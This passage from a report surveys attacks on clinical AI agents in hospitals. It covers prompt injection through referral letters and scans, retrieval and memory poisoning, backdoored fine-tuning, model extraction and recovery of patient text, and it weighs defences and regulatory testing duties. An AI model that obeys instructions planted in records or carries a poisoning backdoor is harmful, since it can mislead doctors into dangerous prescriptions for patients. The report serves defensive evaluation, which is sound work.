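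A copy of the warfarin agent could imitate its advice but couldn't look up a patient's INR or send an order to the hospital's laboratory. If the hospital added a new warning to its guideline store, the original would use it the same day, but the copy would keep giving the old advice until someone retrained it.

For the same reason, an attacker could only partly test attacks on the copy. They could build a substitute guideline store from public documents, but would have to guess how the hospital's software ranks passages and which orders it blocks. They could therefore check whether a sentence gets the model to write the order they want, but not whether that order would reach the pharmacy.

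### Limiting and monitoring queries

A rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a given time. Suppose the vendor allows 200 a day, which is more than most doctors would need. Someone with one stolen login could send the 1,500 queries from the radiology experiment in eight days, but 100,000 would take 500 days. A rate limit is therefore much better at stopping someone from copying everything an agent can do than at protecting one narrow task. However, someone with 50 accounts could send 100,000 queries in ten days.

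Goh and colleagues recommend limiting requests from each IP address, mainly to stop attackers from overloading a system. Hundreds of doctors in a hospital may share one address, so a limit low enough to stop someone from copying the model could also block an emergency department on a busy night.

Monitoring means looking for unusual patterns across many questions. Anthropic lists the typical signs of copying as very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive questions, and content especially useful for training. The US agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

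A hospital's normal traffic can look very similar to a model extraction attack. An agent that drafts 2,000 discharge letters a day from the same template sends many repetitive requests on a narrow subject. If the hospital switches the agent on for every ward at once, its new account may reach maximum usage immediately. A vendor that knows its customers can allow for this, but a company that supplies only the base model may not know that the requests come from a hospital.

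Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that newer methods have reduced the data that copiers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes these methods as restrictions on moving reasoning text between accounts, a two-stage filter for suspicious requests, and penalties such as bans and usage caps. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate held for a hospital sending 20,000 requests a day, the filter could block up to 20 legitimate ones daily.

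These defences also cost money. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, including legitimate ones that its filters stopped by mistake. It adds that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new methods.

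The 90% to 99% figure probably doesn't apply to a clinical agent. It refers to the reasoning text that copiers extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A company that wants to imitate the warfarin agent can instead train on its final recommendations, which the agent has to show to users.

### Changing the answers

A vendor can also make the answers less useful for training, and the US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. If the vendor suspects a customer by mistake, a programming chatbot might give that customer worse code. A doctor using a chatbot in a hospital could get a worse recommendation about warfarin, with no sign that the vendor had changed it.

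Shen and colleagues raise a similar objection to defences that add noise to a model's output, because medical reports must stay accurate. A clinical vendor that suspects copying should refuse to answer or ask the user to prove who they are. Either response may delay care, but the doctor at least knows the agent has not answered.

Vendors can safely withhold information that doctors don't use, such as token probabilities. This slightly inconveniences researchers and software developers. For example, a hospital might use those probabilities to flag uncertain passages in a draft.

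### Training that limits what a model can memorise

Rate limits offer little protection against the recovery of training text, since a single answer can reveal a patient's history. Hospitals can reduce this risk before training by deleting duplicate passages and removing names, addresses and phone numbers. These steps take fairly little work, but a rare disease combined with an unusual job can still identify a patient.

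Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method computes the change each example would make to the model's parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together, and then adds random noise. The shrinking keeps any single example from changing the model very much, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

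The guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one letter. For any set S of possible trained models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy limit, not the limit on image changes, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where the privacy limit fails. If ε is 1, including a patient's letter in the training data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000. The formal guarantee is then weak, although the noise may still reduce memorisation in practice.

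A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare conditions, because the method limits what the model can learn from a few letters. The model can still learn common facts about warfarin, which appear in thousands of letters, but it may not learn an unusual reaction that appears in only three. Training also takes more computing power, since the software has to handle each letter's effect separately.

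The guarantee is also weaker if it covers each letter instead of each patient. For someone with 30 letters in the training data, a limit of ε = 1 per letter becomes a limit of 30 for the patient, which is no practical protection. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one example, but it then needs more noise, which reduces accuracy unless it trains on more patients.

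Another option is to leave patients' letters out of the training data and let the agent fetch the relevant record when a doctor asks a question. The model then has no patient text to memorise, and the hospital can control access to each record. But the record enters the context, where an attacker can use prompt injection to try to make the agent disclose it.

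## Which attacks the evidence covers and which remain untested

Experiments on clinical agents range from exam questions with one added sentence to an attack on a scribe that doctors already use. They fall into five levels of evidence, depending on how closely the test resembles a hospital:

1. **Exam-style questions.** The model answers one self-contained question, usually with a known answer.
2. **Simulated dialogues and documents.** The model talks to an invented patient or reads a letter or scan, then replies in its own words.
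3. **Simulated record systems with tools.** The agent can search records, save memories or take actions, but no patient depends on it.
4. **Deployed products.** Testers attack software that clinicians already use.
5. **Observed patient harm.** Somebody documents an injury and traces it to an attack.

Evidence from a higher level is not always stronger. Zhou and colleagues could add a false sentence to thousands of exam questions and measure its effect, while Mindgard attacked one scribe on one day. But a test on exam questions can't show whether a hospital's software would have blocked a dangerous order.

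None of the studies in the earlier sections reached the fifth level, but an attack could still have injured a patient. A doctor who found a wrong INR in a note would probably blame a typing error or an ordinary AI mistake, and a hospital without detailed logs might never discover the attack.

### Coverage by attack

The table covers the other four levels. "Tested" means the attacker needed only access that a patient, a user or an outside clinic might have. "Strong assumptions" means the experiment gave the attacker unusual control or skipped a step that a real attacker would have to complete. "None cited" means none of the studies in the earlier sections ran such a test on a clinical system. This label is not based on a systematic search, so a test may exist.

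| Attack | Exam-style questions | Dialogues and documents | Record systems with tools | Deployed clinical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection and jailbreaks | Tested: unsafe answers from all five MPIB models shown earlier | Strong assumptions: Lee, Jun and colleagues controlled software between patient and model | Strong assumptions: Kearns edited requests in transit | Tested: Mindgard overrode Heidi's rules from its own account |
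| Indirect prompt injection | Tested: commands in the record almost always misled Llama (Sakib and colleagues) | Tested: words on scans hid cancers (Clusmann and colleagues) | Tested: text fields changed diagnoses in reports (Kearns) | None cited |
| False clinical statements | Tested: one sentence reversed about half of correct answers (Zhou and colleagues) | Tested: models accepted false advice in discharge notes (Omar and colleagues) | Tested: two imitation doctor's notes misled all five models (Kearns) | None cited |
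| Retrieval poisoning | Strong assumptions: Yang, Zheng and colleagues could add to the store and sample it | Strong assumptions: Amirshahi and colleagues gave the model the harmful document | None cited | None cited |
| Memory poisoning | None cited | None cited | Strong assumptions: MINJA needed a memory shared by all users | None cited |
| Poisoned fine-tuning or edited weights, no trigger | Strong assumptions: Han and colleagues edited the model file | Strong assumptions: Yang, Jin and colleagues controlled the training | None cited | None cited |
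| Backdoor that gives dangerous clinical advice | None cited | None cited | None cited | None cited |
| Model extraction | None cited | Tested: Shen and colleagues copied a model that writes X-ray reports | None cited | None cited |
| Recovery of memorised patient text | None cited | None cited | None cited | None cited |
| Making the agent unavailable | None cited | None cited | None cited | None cited |

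The evidence best covers the two attacks that the employee of the outside clinic could carry out with one letter. Even for these, Kearns's agent wrote reports and couldn't prescribe, so no experiment has tested the most dangerous step, in which a false letter leads to a drug order that a doctor approves.

Mindgard's test is the only evidence here from a deployed clinical product, and its testers manipulated only their own sessions. Some further evidence comes from general products, but none of it involves a hospital's agent. Chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania, an invented disease, and Anthropic says that rivals copied Claude on a large scale.

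Studies of backdoors have each covered only part of a clinical attack. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish with 250 poisoned documents. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's output whenever a trigger phrase appeared. No study has combined these elements by testing whether a few hundred poisoned discharge letters can make a model produce a dangerous prescription in response to a realistic trigger.

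The last row concerns attacks that stop doctors from using the agent. In a scenario from Goh and colleagues, attackers repeatedly request an excessively detailed report on the same scan, which ties up computing power and slows the service for everyone else. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* treats loss of access to records and decision support as one of attackers' three main goals. It scores how easy each attack would be on a standard scale for software flaws, using known flaws in other software as stand-ins and stated assumptions where it has no stand-in. These scores can help a hospital decide what to protect first, but they don't count as tests in the table because they are judgments about hypothetical attacks.

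### How realistic are the tests?

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* reviewed studies of how medical language models cope with altered or misleading input. The search covered January 2023 to September 2025 and found 9,440 records, 33 of which met the criteria. Of these 33 studies, 27 appeared in 2025, and 17 were preprints on a single server.

Two physicians judged whether each test resembled real clinical use. They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician could ask the same question or set the same task in routine work, even if some of the information was wrong. Of the 33 studies, 11 met this standard, 19 did not, and three were mixed. Fifteen of the 19 were judged implausible because they used intentional misrepresentation, such as hidden instructions or a request to defend an answer known to be wrong.

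The standard excludes attackers by design. Clinicians rarely try to deceive their own software, so the reviewers classed deliberate deception as implausible. Of the thirteen studies that used prompts designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, only one counted as fully plausible. The experiments by Clusmann and colleagues on scans and by Omar and colleagues on invented tests and diseases both failed the standard. The figure of 11 out of 33 therefore shows how much of the research resembles honest use. It is not a serious criticism of security research, because it doesn't measure how much of that research resembles a real attack.

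A security tester should ask whether an attacker could have put the malicious text into the model's input. Words on a scan from an outside clinic are fairly realistic by that standard. Hidden instructions in a patient's own message are less realistic, because the attacker would need to control software between the patient and the model.

The review's standard also separates cases in which the model receives the same input. If a doctor asks the model to help make sense of a referral letter that gives an INR of 1.4, the test is plausible if someone mistyped 4.1 but implausible if an employee of the clinic invented the number to deceive the hospital. Eight of the 11 plausible studies used misleading prompts, so they may also be useful evidence about false clinical statements, although they were not necessarily designed with attackers in mind.

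Two of the review's other criticisms apply fully to security research. Nearly all of the studies tested a model's response to single prompts, whereas an attack through long-term memory takes several conversations. Involving experts also did not ensure realism, since only eight of the 19 studies that included them had plausible designs. According to the review, the evidence is too weak to support conclusions about decision-support software in actual clinical use.

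### Models, records, languages and speech

The review lists each study's task and method, but its main table doesn't give the model version, the source of the patient data, the language or whether the study used audio. The individual experiments provide some of these details.

#### Models still in service

At least three of the clinical experiments included models released in 2026. Zhou and colleagues attacked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lee, Jang and Choi added GPT-5.5 to their benchmark, and Lee, Banerjee and Lee studied GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as they looked up patient records. Only the last study gave the models tools, and its misleading claims came from the user, not from a letter or another outside document. The main attack on EHRAgent's shared memory used GPT-4.

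It is hard to say how many of the older models hospitals still use. A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the doctor sees, or keep an old model for years because it has already tested the product with that model. A hospital can't tell which results apply to its agent until it knows which model the agent runs on.

#### Real records

Several teams used real patient data. Omar and colleagues altered real discharge summaries, Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients, and Yang, Jin and colleagues trained and tested models on summaries of notes from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III. Dong and colleagues attacked an agent that searched MIMIC-III and another intensive-care database.

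MIMIC-III's records end in 2012, long before language models drafted notes, so they can't show how often a false sentence passes from one agent's draft to the next. In all of these experiments, the researchers worked with copies of the data. Attacking a live record system could injure someone, but a hospital could run the same attack in a test copy of its own system that contains only invented patient records.

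#### Other languages

Most of the evidence is in English, and much of it comes from US exam questions and notes from a Boston hospital. One of the 33 studies in the review attacked models with questions from the Chinese dental licensing exam, and others may have used languages that the table doesn't list. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that performance may differ across languages and cultural settings.

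Language affects defences as well as attacks. A filter trained mainly on English commands might miss the same command in Turkish or Vietnamese, while the model it protects could process both languages. Hospitals that treat patients from abroad receive letters in many languages, so an attacker could exploit this without doing anything unusual.

#### Speech

None of the studies in the earlier sections played speech to a scribe. Mindgard tested the scribe Heidi with typed messages. The review would have missed many tests of scribes because it excluded software that only summarises information.

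Spoken attacks on ambient scribes are probably the largest gap between what researchers test and what hospitals use. Most US hospitals have these scribes, and anyone in the consulting room can speak to one. A test would be fairly simple: an actor playing a patient could say a sentence addressed to the software, or falsely claim that another doctor had stopped her warfarin, and the testers could check what reached the draft note. They would also need recordings without an attack for comparison, since scribes make mistakes in ordinary visits too.

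### Can tests on images show that an agent is safe?

Researchers have attacked medical image classifiers for longer than they have attacked clinical agents. Suppose the vendor of the warfarin agent also sells a chest X-ray classifier that resisted every attack in a demanding test. The vendor presents this result as evidence that its agent is safe too. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The test on images and the attack on the agent exploit the same weakness.
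2. The attacker has the same access in both cases.
3. Success means the same thing.
4. The test covers all the inputs that matter.

The table shows how far each premise holds.

| Attack on the agent | Same weakness | Same access | Same success | All relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to a scan the agent reads | Yes | Yes | Partly: a false report instead of a wrong label | Only within the chosen limit |
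| Prompt injection | No | No | No | No |
| False clinical statement | No | No | No | No |
| Retrieval poisoning | Only if the attacker alters stored images | No | No | No |
| Memory poisoning or misuse of tools | Mostly no | No | No | No |
| Backdoor through fine-tuning | Largely | Largely | Partly: chosen advice instead of a chosen label | No |
| Model extraction | Largely | Largely | Partly: similar text instead of matching labels | No |

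The first premise doesn't hold for most attacks that use text. An X-ray classifier doesn't follow written instructions, so even a perfect score on its test wouldn't show whether the agent treats text in a letter as an instruction.

When the second premise fails, the comparison usually makes the agent look safer than it is, because far more people could write a false letter than compute a change to an X-ray. The vendor's test gave the attacker more knowledge, but that would make it stricter only if both attackers were exploiting the same weakness.

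The third premise fails because a wrong label doesn't correspond to any single failure of an agent. The agent might repeat a harmless error, recommend a dangerous drug, order it, or disclose another patient's record. MPIB's clinical harm event rate captures some of these differences in severity.

The fourth premise is the hardest to repair, because the limit ε on changes to an image has no useful equivalent for a letter. The premise doesn't fully hold even when the agent reads X-rays, since an instruction written across the scan in bright text changes the image by far more than a small ε.

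The vendor could defend the weaker conclusion that a company which secured its classifier well probably took similar care with its agent. The classifier's security is reasonable evidence about the company's engineers, and it would be stronger if the same people had built both products. But it is weak evidence of how the agent handles a particular false letter.

Evidence that a defence fails generalises better than evidence that it works. Levy and colleagues attacked five advanced imaging defences with methods adapted to each, and all five failed. The defence by Sakib and colleagues also did much worse against an attacker who could revise the false passage after each attempt. The backdoored X-ray classifier kept nearly normal accuracy on ordinary images, and poisoned language models kept most of their exam scores. Tests of an agent should therefore include an attacker who knows about the defence,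 and good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't prove that a model is clean.

Goh and colleagues suggest replacing exam questions with tests of complex reasoning, which would be more likely to expose a poisoned model's faulty logic. MedHELM, for example, combines 37 benchmarks that cover 22 kinds of medical task. The suggestion is sensible but needs testing on models known to be poisoned, because a model that has learned one false claim about warfarin could still reason correctly about hundreds of patients whose care doesn't involve the drug. Goh and colleagues also describe MedSafetyBench, which measures how models respond to openly unsafe requests, such as disclosing a patient's records to unauthorised people. A good score on MedSafetyBench doesn't show that a model would resist being misled by a false sentence in a letter.

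### What official texts ask developers to test

#### Does the agent count as a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition:

- It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
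- It displays or analyses medical information, such as records and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that meet the third condition. It also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that recommends a single antibiotic for a professional to consider. An agent that warns about warfarin and suggests an antibiotic may therefore not be regulated as a device if the doctor can check its reasons. An agent that reads X-rays, advises patients directly or supports urgent decisions would not meet the conditions. One that placed orders without the doctor would have difficulty meeting the third condition.

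The fourth condition relies on the doctor's review, which is a weak defence against several of these attacks. If someone has poisoned the guideline store, a doctor checking the agent's reasons may read the forged page. FDA recommends that software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data, but a forged INR of 1.4 may be none of these. The guidance offers some protection against unreliable sources. In one of its examples, device oversight still applies to software that bases a diagnostic recommendation on information nobody can trace to accepted sources. That might cover an agent that relies on any preprint it finds.

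#### Tests for devices

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) applies only to devices. Its recommendations are not binding, although US law separately requires makers of certain internet-capable devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The recommended tests include:

- checks that each protection works against the threats the manufacturer has identified
- misuse cases, along with malformed and unexpected inputs
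- searches for known weaknesses and for ways to combine them
- penetration testing, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would

The manufacturer should repeat security testing regularly after release, for example every year. It should also describe how the device and connected systems would withstand an attack that could harm several patients at once. A poisoned guideline page would be a clear example of such an attack if the agent is a device.

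These tests may miss a false referral letter, depending on which threats the manufacturer has listed. Fuzz testing, which uses malformed input, might send the agent a file with missing fields or random characters. It would miss a well-written letter with a false INR because the letter isn't malformed. Penetration testers could try such a letter, but only if their task included it.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with AI more directly. It was still a draft in July 2026, and FDA's published plans list the final version on the B-list, the agency's lower-priority group. The draft gives seven examples of risks that cyberattacks could create or worsen, including data poisoning, model stealing, leaks of training data and model evasion. At a minimum, FDA wants developers to do fuzz and penetration testing and explain why their tests suit their model's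 risks.

The seven examples do not include prompt injection, although the list is not meant to be complete. The draft describes evasion as altering inputs so that a model makes incorrect classifications, which fits an X-ray classifier much better than an agent that obeys a command in a letter. A developer who followed the examples closely could test thoroughly for poisoning and altered images and still miss prompt injection, the easiest attack on its agent.

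Industry guidance can fill in some of the detail. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points developers to AAMI CR515:2025, which explains how to identify threats to medical devices that use machine learning.

#### European law and NIST's taxonomy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, developers will have to take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A letter containing malicious instructions fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake, although the article doesn't name prompt injection.

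These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products, including many medical devices, that already need outside safety assessment under other EU laws. A scribe that only drafts notes may fall into neither group. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* argues that any clinical application able to meaningfully influence decisions should count as high-risk, a broader standard than the law's.

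NIST's taxonomy comes closest to covering the attacks in the table. It includes poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks, and both direct and indirect prompt injection, and it can be used for any agent, whether or not the agent is legally a device. But it is a voluntary reference that defines attacks and discusses possible defences, so a vendor can use its vocabulary without having tested anything.

### A duty is not a test result

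A legal duty to address an attack does not guarantee that a vendor has tested its defence or that the defence performed well. Suppose Article 15 applies to the warfarin agent in 2028. The vendor could write in its files that a filter protects the agent against malicious letters, whether it had tested the filter on 20 English letters with obvious commands or on thousands of letters from attackers who knew how the filter worked. Only the second test would provide much evidence that the filter works, though the legal duty would be the same in both cases.

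Mindgard tested Heidi while Australia's regulator was still reviewing whether products like it were medical devices. Vendors may also run tests they never publish. Under the FDA's draft, a device's public summary can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so unpublished tests may cover some of the table's empty cells.

A hospital buying an agent can ask to see those answers. The FDA recommends that a penetration test report describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. For an agent, the hospital should also ask for the model version, the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the definition of success and the error rate without an attack. If the vendor has since changed the model, the guideline store or the agent's permissions, the hospital should ask for a repeat test.
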